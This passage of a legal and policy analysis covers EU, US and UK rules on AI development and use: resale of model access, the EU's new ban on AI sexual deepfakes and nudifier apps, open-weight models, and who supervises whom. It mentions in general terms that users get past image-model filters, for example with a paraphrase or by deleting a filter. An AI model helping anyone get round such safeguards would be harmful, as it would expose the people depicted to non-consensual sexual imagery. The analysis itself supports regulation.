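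The method used to copy a model in this case could also give an attacker access to a model with dangerous abilities. Resale hides both the final user and the purpose from the developer, so a capability limit that relies on account checks is only as strong as the checks of the least careful reseller. Filters that refuse dangerous requests still work, because the requests reach the developer's machines. Legislators could require resellers to identify their customers, although a seller in Beijing could ignore an American or European law.

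Resale, hosting and rebranding affect a use ban less, because a regulator does not need to know which model an employer used or who sold it. If workers complain about mood reports, the regulator can order their employer to stop, even if the employer bought access from a proxy service that used false accounts. The ban fails when nobody can identify the final user, as with a fraudster who pays a proxy service, or when the user is outside the regulator's reach.

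### Exporting systems that the EU bans

EU companies can sell banned systems to users outside the EU. AlgorithmWatch's *As of February 2025* (2025) calls this a dangerous loophole. The bans cover systems placed on the EU market or used in the EU, and foreign systems whose output is used there. If a French software firm sells its mood-reading tool only to an employer in Brazil, which uses it on workers there, nobody breaks Article 5.

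The answer may change if the employer is European. The Act applies to deployers established in the EU, and the ban on emotion recognition at work does not expressly require the workplace to be in the EU. A German company that runs the tool from Munich on its staff in Brazil therefore probably violates the ban, although the French firm could lawfully sell the same tool to a Brazilian competitor.

Critics raised the issue before the EU adopted the Act. In Amnesty International's *Lawmakers reluctant to stop EU companies profiting from surveillance and abuse* (December 2023), Mher Hakobyan called it a "flagrant double-standard" to restrict technologies at home for human rights reasons while allowing their sale abroad. The 2026 amendments added bans but did not stop exports, and EDRi lists exports among the problems still to be addressed.

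One defence of the current rule is that Brazil can decide for itself what employers there may do. This defence is reasonable where a country has working labour law and courts, but weak where the buyer is a government that uses the system against its own citizens, because that government will not enforce a ban against itself. The European seller is then the only party in the chain that an EU regulator can reach.

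An export ban would work best for products whose only purpose is banned, such as software built to score employees' moods. It would work less well for a general face-reading tool, because the tool also has lawful uses and the exporter may not know what a foreign buyer intends. Regulators would then have to ask exporters to investigate their buyers, and a buyer could hide its purpose by ordering through a reseller.

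## Sexual deepfakes as a case where both parties are bound

Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images, videos or audio of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. The new bans set out separately when a provider breaks them and when a deployer does, whereas most of Article 5 leaves readers to work out which duties fall on each. The bans therefore show how a legislature can divide responsibility for a single harm.

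### From Grok to Article 5

Apps that "undress" a person in an ordinary photograph, known as nudifiers, had been spreading for years. According to *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026), the largest wave of public attention came from Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. In early 2026, people on X used Grok to make large numbers of sexual deepfakes of people who had not agreed to them, including children.

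The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act did not include a ban of this kind. The Council and the European Parliament each added one in March 2026, and the final text is more detailed than either version, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The amending law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, does not name Grok, but its preamble refers to the widespread use of such systems. The timing suggests that the Grok episode at least made the ban easier to pass.

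Grok was a general chatbot, so a law that banned only purpose-built nudifiers would probably not have covered it.

### What the provider and the deployer must each avoid

A provider may not put a system on the EU market, or supply it for first use, if either of these applies:

1. Making the banned material is the system's intended purpose.
2. The system makes such output reasonably foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification, and it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

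"Reproducible" appears to exclude a result that nobody can repeat. The words about modification exclude output that is possible only after someone has substantially rebuilt the system. The safeguards must reliably prevent the material, account for foreseeable misuse, and correct misuse that the provider notices or others report. A filter that worked at launch is therefore not enough if the provider later ignores a known way around it.

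Recital 12, a preamble paragraph that explains the bans, lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, and detecting abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely.

The recital is a little more lenient than the article, which requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the output. Suppose users try to make such images a million times a month and the filters stop 99% of the attempts. That is a large reduction, but 10,000 images still get through. The European Commission may clarify what counts as adequate in its guidelines, a draft of which is open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to the Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

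A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the material, including by bypassing a safeguard or misusing a lawful tool. Using an unsafe tool for something lawful, or producing a banned image by accident, does not break the ban.

Each duty applies whether or not the other party has complied. A provider can be in breach before anyone has made an image, and a deployer can be in breach even if the provider's safeguards were good. Both may be in breach if a deployer exploits a weak filter.

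For both parties, the ban on images of adults covers only intimate parts and sexually explicit activity, so a tool that puts a real woman in a bikini without her consent falls outside it. The ban also does not cover cartoons, or brightening or captioning an existing intimate picture, but it does cover making such a picture more revealing.

### Why the ability to make images stays lawful

According to Recital 12, the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate or alter images, video and audio. A laboratory can therefore train a model that draws the human body accurately, and keep improving it, without breaking the ban. The provider's duty begins when a system reaches the market or a deployer. Even then, the provider can leave the ability in the model and block access to that ability. OpenAI and Google, for example, block requests for nude pictures of a person,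 although Köver notes that people can get around those blocks.

This makes the ban much weaker than a law that forbids an ability outright, but the provider's second branch still works like a capability limit. Article 5 lists a system's "capabilities" among the features that can make the output foreseeable, and a provider can be in breach before anyone has misused the system. A provider also needs to test what its system will produce, because it can hardly show that its safeguards work without doing so. In practice, it must look for one specific dangerous ability and either make it hard to reach or keep the system off the market.

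The second branch is reasonable for this harm because a provider can see most of the relevant facts. Unlike a model that writes only the text of a phishing email, an image service handles the photograph, the request and the result. The main fact it cannot see is whether an adult depicted in a sexual image consented. The provider's task is simpler for child sexual abuse material because consent is irrelevant.

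A successful test of whether a system can generate that material produces it, so Recital 13 leaves room for legitimate testing of a system's compliance where national law allows a defence. The ban on images of adults needs no such exception because testers can use photographs of people who have consented.

### Five cases

The table separates what Article 5 and the recital settle from what remains open to interpretation.

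| Case | What the text settles | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hosted image service with weak filters | The provider is in breach if its safeguards are inadequate. So is a deployer who makes the images on purpose. | How much a filter must stop |
| Dedicated nudifier app | The provider is in breach because of the app's purpose. | What proof of consent would make such an app lawful |
| Openly released image model | Open-source systems have no exemption from this ban. | Whether weights alone count as an AI system |
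| Hobbyist's fine-tuned version | Nobody may market a system intended for such images. | Whether sharing a file for free counts as marketing a system |
| Innocent user of an unsafe tool | The user is not in breach, though the provider may be. | When repeated "accidents" reveal a purpose |

Suppose a company hosts an image generator that rejects the word "naked" but accepts an obvious paraphrase. The company is very likely in breach, because anyone in the business would expect customers to try the paraphrase, it works every time, and it requires no technical change. A photographer who uses the paraphrase on a client's portrait is also in breach, but a travel agent who uses the service to make posters is not.

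A company with strong filters does not automatically break the ban if a customer finds an ingenious way past them, but it has to respond once it learns of the problem. Recital 12 suggests that companies which keep control of their systems, for instance by offering them through a website, could also track and report misuse, within the limits of privacy law.

The service may run on another laboratory's model. Article 5 refers to AI systems, not models, so a laboratory that supplied only the model is probably not liable under this ban. The ban would apply to the laboratory if it offered its own image service.

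A dedicated nudifier, a site that advertises undressing people, falls under the first branch. Ordinary filters do not help it, because the banned output is what it sells. Its best defence would be that it depicts only people who have consented, but under the recital, an app intended for such images needs a means of reliably collecting and demonstrating that consent.

Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, found that the largest sites relied mainly on checkboxes and pop-up warnings. These are almost certainly inadequate, because the person who ticks the box is the one uploading the photograph and may not know the person in it.

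The same investigation tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture of a person. None rejected the picture because of its content, eight began undressing the person without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The test could not produce a banned image, because the person did not exist, but it is still good evidence that the sites check very little. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators will need either full insight into how the sites process photographs or a legally protected way to test them with real photographs that people have donated.

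On the day the ban took effect, nine of the ten most-visited nudifier sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy. In October the ten sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU, about a sixth of their worldwide total. The only one that appeared to have gone offline was governed by Estonian law, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge enforcement, but most of these operators had not withdrawn voluntarily by then.

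Other companies help customers find and use the sites. Mantzarlis found that the sites still depended on firms such as Cloudflare and Google, and that the platform behind one of them advertised on Meta. The ban probably does not cover a company that supplies only web hosting or advertising space, because such a company does not provide the AI system. An app store is a harder case because it distributes the app itself. The Commission has used a different law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Apple, Google and Meta what they are doing about nudifiers.

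"Gateway" pages are another gap. They show a named person's portrait or biography beside a link to a nudifier, but contain no AI system themselves. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 22 of them on such pages. Shultz and colleagues want the EU's rules to cover these pages, and want app stores, payment firms, hosts and domain registrars to be required to check their customers.

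When a developer publishes an image model's weights, strangers can run the model at home. Under the AI Act's original preamble, a model becomes a system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. On that basis, publishing the weights alone would not break the ban, and Alexandersson (2026) also doubts that it would in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, a Swedish commentary. Yet Recital 12 mentions open-source releases when discussing which corrections are reasonable, so legislators evidently expected the ban to cover some of them. The ban most likely covers a release that includes a working program, or an online demonstration that anyone can try.

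If the ban does apply, a provider's duties depend largely on the phrase "significant technical modification". *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a watchdog's test in which seven of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face undressed a woman in response to a plain request. A plain request involves no modification, so the provider of such a tool would need adequate safeguards.

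It is less clear whether the developer's duty applies if a user must first delete a filter. Deleting it may take one line of code, which is a technical change but hardly a significant one. If it does not count as significant, the developer has to build protection into the weights, for example by removing sexual images from the training data. Fine-tuning the model on thousands of nude pictures is much more likely to count as significant, and would then fall outside the original developer's duty.

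During negotiations in April, AlgorithmWatch (2026) argued that nobody can guarantee that users will never get past a safeguard. It objected to making providers or deployers liable for every conceivable use of a product. The final text partly meets this objection by requiring only reasonable safeguards and by taking the method of release into account when later corrections are judged. An open developer might reasonably respond by publishing a corrected version and warning users.

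At least two of the sites that Mantzarlis examined sent photographs to a model they labelled Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The sites' operators are the clearest targets for enforcement, because they built systems for a banned purpose. Their use of Qwen does not by itself make Alibaba liable. A regulator would first have to ask what Alibaba released and how much the operators had changed it.

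Suppose a hobbyist fine-tunes the open model to undress people and posts the result for free. Alexandersson says this person counts as a provider, and Köver says that whoever removes an open model's safeguards is responsible for the modified system. Both readings fit the purpose of the ban, and either would relieve the original developer of liability. But the new paragraphs of Article 5 contain no special rule about people who modify a model, so liability depends on the Act's general definitions.

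Those definitions may not cover some hobbyists. Hobbyists often share add-ons, which are small files that change a model's behaviour but do nothing without the model, and a court might not regard these as AI systems. The Act also defines supply on the market as supply "in the course of a commercial activity", even if the product is free. A hobbyist who charges for downloads or runs the tool as a paid website probably meets that condition, but one who posts a single file and earns nothing may not.

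This is the weakest part of the ban, because thousands of people can use a free file with an obvious purpose. A regulator could still pursue anyone who builds the file into a commercial site. The hobbyist might also break other laws, including criminal ones.

A hobbyist can also weaken a model's safeguards while trying to improve something harmless, such as lighting or skin texture. If the hobbyist then offers the altered version as a system on the market, the second branch could apply, because it does not require a bad purpose.

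Suppose a clothing shop uses a poorly protected image service to add clothes to photographs of its models, and one result shows a model naked. The shop has not broken the ban, because it did not use the service to make such images, and it doesn't have to inspect the service's safeguards. The provider may be in breach, and the image could be useful evidence of that.

If the same shop produced and kept dozens of such images, a regulator could reasonably infer that they were the purpose. Publishing even one could violate privacy or criminal law, but the ban itself concerns only how people make the images.

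### The private user

The ban is least certain to cover someone who secretly uses AI at home to make nude images of a classmate or neighbour, though most people would consider that person the guiltiest. Alexandersson says the ban binds private individuals, but Article 5 forbids use only by deployers, a term that excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

The Commission's view that criminal activity is never purely personal may close this gap in some countries. On that view, the user would count as a deployer if making the image is a crime where they live. Where only sharing it is a crime, a person who makes an image and keeps it might not count as one. The provider's duty is especially important here because it protects the neighbour whether or not the user counts as a deployer.

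### A US law on publishing and a British offence on tools

Criminal laws can reach private users more directly. The US Take It Down Act, which took effect in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, subject to certain conditions. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if a child.

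Since 19 May 2026, the Act has also required platforms that carry users' content to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. Both parts of the Act are now in force. The Act does not require AI developers to add safeguards or limit what their models can do.

Someone who posts a deepfake is liable under the Act whether it came from Grok, a nudifier or an open model on a home computer. Open weights and fine-tuning therefore make little legal difference, although they can make the person harder to find. But if a nudifier sends a picture only to the customer who ordered it, and the customer doesn't share it, probably no one has published it. The duty to remove an image also starts only after someone has found it and complained.

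Shultz and colleagues make the same criticism of the EU's older rules, which apply after the harm has occurred and depend on victims to find the material. The EU is ahead of the United States on prevention because it requires providers to act before anyone makes an image, but it is behind on removal because neither the Digital Services Act nor the new amendments set a fixed deadline.

Several countries also punish people for making the images. In England and Wales, a 2025 law makes it an offence to intentionally create an intimate image of someone without consent or a reasonable belief in consent, according to *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* (Bailie, 2026), a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly. South Korea goes further, with up to seven years in prison for creating a sexual deepfake and up to three for possessing or watching one. These laws cover even a man who makes a fake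 nude image of his neighbour and tells nobody, but the police can enforce them only if they discover what he did.

In February 2025, the British government also announced an offence aimed at the tools, which it included in the Crime and Policing Bill. The offence covers making, adapting, possessing or supplying anything made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images, including a computer program or electronic information. The maximum sentence is five years. Possession alone is enough, so a hobbyist who made an add-on to create such images would commit the offence even without sharing or selling it. This is stricter than the EU's ban, which may not cover a free add-on.

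Separate British offences cover nudification tools. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators*, published on 15 October 2026, gives police guidance on these offences, which it describes as new. It does not cover the offence on child abuse tools, so it does not show that prosecutors can already use that offence.

The British offence on child abuse tools is narrower than the EU's ban in another respect, because it covers only tools that someone made or adapted to produce child abuse images. Suppose a general image model can produce such images only because its developer failed to clean the training data. The offence would not apply, because nobody made or adapted the model for that purpose. The EU's second branch could apply to a provider that offered an image service built on the model without adequate safeguards.

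## How the split between development and use divides regulators

When a legislature chooses whether to regulate AI developers or deployers, it also largely decides who will supervise them. The United States has so few frontier developers that one expert body can oversee them all, and few governments could staff several such bodies. The employers, banks and hospitals that use AI are far more numerous than developers. Supervising them takes inspectors who know local labour or banking law and can visit a workplace, so the job usually falls to national, state or sector authorities.

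Bullock bases his case for a single expert body on the limits of state regulators. Illinois's law requires large developers to hire auditors, but the developers pay them, and no state agency has explicit power to write detailed rules for the audits. He expects auditors to compete by being undemanding. In California, Elon Musk's xAI complies with the transparency law by publishing a minimal framework, and Bullock sees no realistic way for the state to demand more. A federal agency could license auditors and set minimum standards for what developers publish.

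But if that one body is slow or uninterested, others may be unable to step in. Bullock himself notes that Howard Lutnick, whose Commerce Department would run the federal system, has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns.

### Who supervises whom in the EU

The AI Act gives the European Commission sole authority over general-purpose models, which it exercises through its AI Office. Under the July 2026 amendments, the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the AI Office is also the only supervisor of certain AI systems:

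- systems built on a general-purpose model, if the same company or corporate group developed both
- systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine, or are one themselves

The AI Office supervises the providers of these systems. It supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's group. National authorities still supervise other deployers, as well as providers that build on an unrelated company's model.

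| Version of the staff tool | Who supervises the tool's provider? | Who supervises the employer? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An independent software firm builds it on the laboratory's model | National authority | National authority |
| The laboratory, or a company in its group, builds and sells it | AI Office | National authority |
| The laboratory builds it and uses it on its own staff | AI Office | AI Office |

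In every row, the AI Office supervises the laboratory's general-purpose model.

The corporate-group rule has four exceptions, which leave national authorities in charge:

- systems related to products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices
- systems for critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply
- certain systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide
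- systems for the administration of justice

According to the preamble, national authorities should keep responsibility where specialised supervision exists. A banking supervisor, for example, already knows how a bank decides on loans. The EU's own institutions are also outside the AI Office's remit, because the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees them.

A national authority that suspects a breach by a company the AI Office supervises can't take over the case, but it can send the Office a reasoned request. The Office must say within four months whether it will act and, if not, explain why. Four months is a long wait for workers whose employer uses the company's system to read their moods, but the national authority can usually deal with the employer directly in the meantime.

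The AI Office can enter business premises, demand explanations of how a system works, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover until the company complies. The amendments require the Office to have adequate resources but leave the amount to the normal EU budget.

Because the rule depends on ownership, supervision of the staff tool would move from a national authority to the AI Office if the laboratory bought the software firm, even if the code stayed the same. Supervision would probably also move if the software firm fine-tuned the model so heavily that it became the provider of a new general-purpose model, since it would then have developed both the model and the system.

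Who enforces the ban on sexual deepfakes also depends on ownership. Grok is part of X, a very large online platform, so the AI Office supervises its provider. National authorities supervise the nudifier sites that appear to run on Alibaba's Qwen model, assuming the sites' operators have no corporate tie to Alibaba. This leaves national authorities with most of the small operators, which hide and are harder to find than a large company like Grok's provider.

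### The American plan to suspend state laws on development

In the United States, Congress can override state law, a power called pre-emption. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* in June. Section 121 would have stopped states for three years from making or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still have regulated what happens at or after deployment, including how companies distribute, offer and use AI systems. The draft would also have preserved general laws and people's right to sue under common law.

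The draft's definition of development covers training, fine-tuning and deciding before release whether a model meets "safety or capability thresholds". A capability limit is therefore a rule about development almost by definition. A state ban on using AI to read workers' emotions is a rule about use, so it would have remained in force.

A state attorney general could have opted in to receive audit reports on large developers and sue those that broke the federal audit rules. California could therefore have helped enforce the federal standard, but could not have set a stricter one.

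The federal duties were much narrower than the ban on state laws. They applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and only if the developer had more than $50 million in annual revenue. The ban covered the development of any AI model and treated anyone who fine-tuned a model as the developer of the result. A state therefore could not have required the software firm to test its fine-tuned model before release, even though the firm would probably have had no federal duty to test it.

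Bullock calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thinks this breadth would make it harmful on balance. He would accept Congress replacing the state laws on catastrophic risk with stronger federal ones if it left other state laws alone.

### Who supported it, and what came next

Four other House members, two from each party, joined Obernolte and Trahan in releasing the draft. The two sponsors argued that the most advanced systems are "built in one state and used in all 50", according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan of the privacy association IAPP pointed out that the draft appeared to let state laws on AI use multiply.

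The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, and industry, civil society and labour groups also opposed it, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Americans for Responsible Innovation warned in *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws* (2026) that the draft would freeze laws protecting children, workers and consumers. The group's president, Brad Carson, called pre-emption a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk, but said this did not justify overriding the states.

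The sponsors' argument is stronger for development than for use, because a laboratory usually trains one model for the whole country and the strictest state can therefore set the rule for everyone. An employer with offices in Texas and California, by contrast, can follow different rules in each. Carson replies that states have acted as a backstop while Congress stalled. That is a good reason not to suspend state laws until a federal replacement works.

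The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the draft in July, still aimed to prevent a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But its pre-emption was narrower than the draft's. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, welcomed the change in a statement on Capitol Releases.

The three competing bills of late 2026 (the revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act) go further and would leave stronger state laws in place. In her office's announcement, Rep. Sara Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling". Her Republican co-sponsor Celeste Maloy says it leaves room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards.

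The Senate may still be pursuing pre-emption of state AI laws. In September, Stan relayed a Reuters report that a draft by Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar would override them. The text was not public at the time, so the draft's reach is unknown. The draft matters because Thune, as majority leader, has great influence over what the Senate votes on.

A federal minimum that states can exceed avoids gaps, but it leaves laboratories with more than one supervisor. A laboratory could satisfy the federal regulator and still have to add a safeguard for California.

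### Three rules on the boundary

Congress has not enacted any of these proposals, so no court has had to apply the June draft's distinction between development and use. If another bill revives that distinction, some state rules will be hard to classify.

According to Bullock, no existing pre-emption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating". The phrase is narrower than "relating to", which would cover almost any law that mentions AI, but arguably broader than "expressly regulates", which covers only laws that name the forbidden subject. He expects courts to look at what a state law does, whatever its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from certain pigs because it worked as "a command to slaughterhouses", which only federal law could regulate.

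| State rule | If it regulates development | If it regulates use or distribution | More likely reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers must disclose training data | The state can't enforce it for three years | The state can apply it to large and small developers | Development |
| Nobody may develop a system for a forbidden purpose | The state must wait until someone offers or uses the system | The state can act before release | Development, if the firm trains or fine-tunes a model |
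| The host of a chatbot must have safeguards | The state can't set or tighten the safeguards | The state can do both | Depends on whether the host can comply without retraining |

**Disclosing training data.** Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to publish information about their training data, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. The summary they publish describes choices they made during training, and they need records from that stage to write it, though a defender of the law could say that it regulates how they offer a model to the public, since they can publish a summary without training the model any differently. Bullock thinks the June draft would almost certainly have overridden the law.

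The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) agreed, partly because the law has no size threshold. It wanted such duties to apply only to frontier developers, so that start-ups and open-source developers would be exempt. California could instead have tried to make employers disclose the data behind their AI tools, but most employers don't know what that data is. The EU treats its own duty to summarise training data as a rule about development, so the AI Office enforces it.

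Texas's House Bill 149 bans both developing and deploying AI systems for certain harmful purposes. Bullock lists it among the laws the draft would almost certainly have overridden, because it includes bans on development. The deployment ban would have a good chance of surviving if a court were willing to separate the two.

Even the part about development might survive in some cases, because the draft protects the development of *models*, which it defines as sets of weights. Suppose a firm takes an existing model, leaves the weights alone, and writes instructions and an interface that encourage users to harm themselves. It has developed a harmful system but not a model, so Texas could probably still act. If the firm instead fine-tunes the model on messages that encourage suicide, it becomes a developer under the draft. Texas could not act against the training itself and would have to wait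 until the firm offered the result to someone, or rely on a general criminal law.

**Safeguards on a hosted model.** California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to have safety protocols, with extra protection for users they know to be minors (Future of Privacy Forum, *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*). According to DLA Piper (2025), the protocols must prevent conversations about suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and operators must remind minors every three hours that they are talking to an AI.

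The reminder is easy to classify, because an operator can add it with ordinary software after the model is finished, but the ban on harmful conversations is harder. That duty concerns how the operator runs its service if a filter around the model can stop such conversations, but it works as a command to the developer, much like the ban on selling pork, if only further training can stop them. DLA Piper's lawyers thought the June draft would not affect companion chatbot laws, while Bullock thought this was uncertain for laws that companies can realistically satisfy only through training. His view fits the draft's definitions better, because an operator that retrains a chatbot to comply becomes the developer of the new version, and everything it does before releasing that version counts as development.

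A state could therefore lose the power to impose a rule by setting a higher standard. Suppose filters can stop 99% of harmful conversations, but stopping 99.9% requires retraining the model. A state that required 99% would be regulating a service, but requiring 99.9% might count as regulating development. That could change as filters improve. If the same model were available for download, the protection would have to be in the weights, so the duty would clearly concern development.

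California's vetoed AB 1064 would have been at greater risk. It would have prohibited offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harms. It was worded as a rule about who may receive a product, but a company that wanted to serve children would have had to change what the product could do.

Suspending only development laws may also lead states to regulate deployers instead of developers, even where developers could prevent the harm more cheaply. In the earlier invented example, a state that could regulate only use would have to impose €50 million of checks on 10,000 deployers to prevent harm that the developer could prevent for €2 million. The June draft's federal safety duties would not have filled that gap, because they dealt with catastrophic risk and the flaw in the example causes only ordinary losses.
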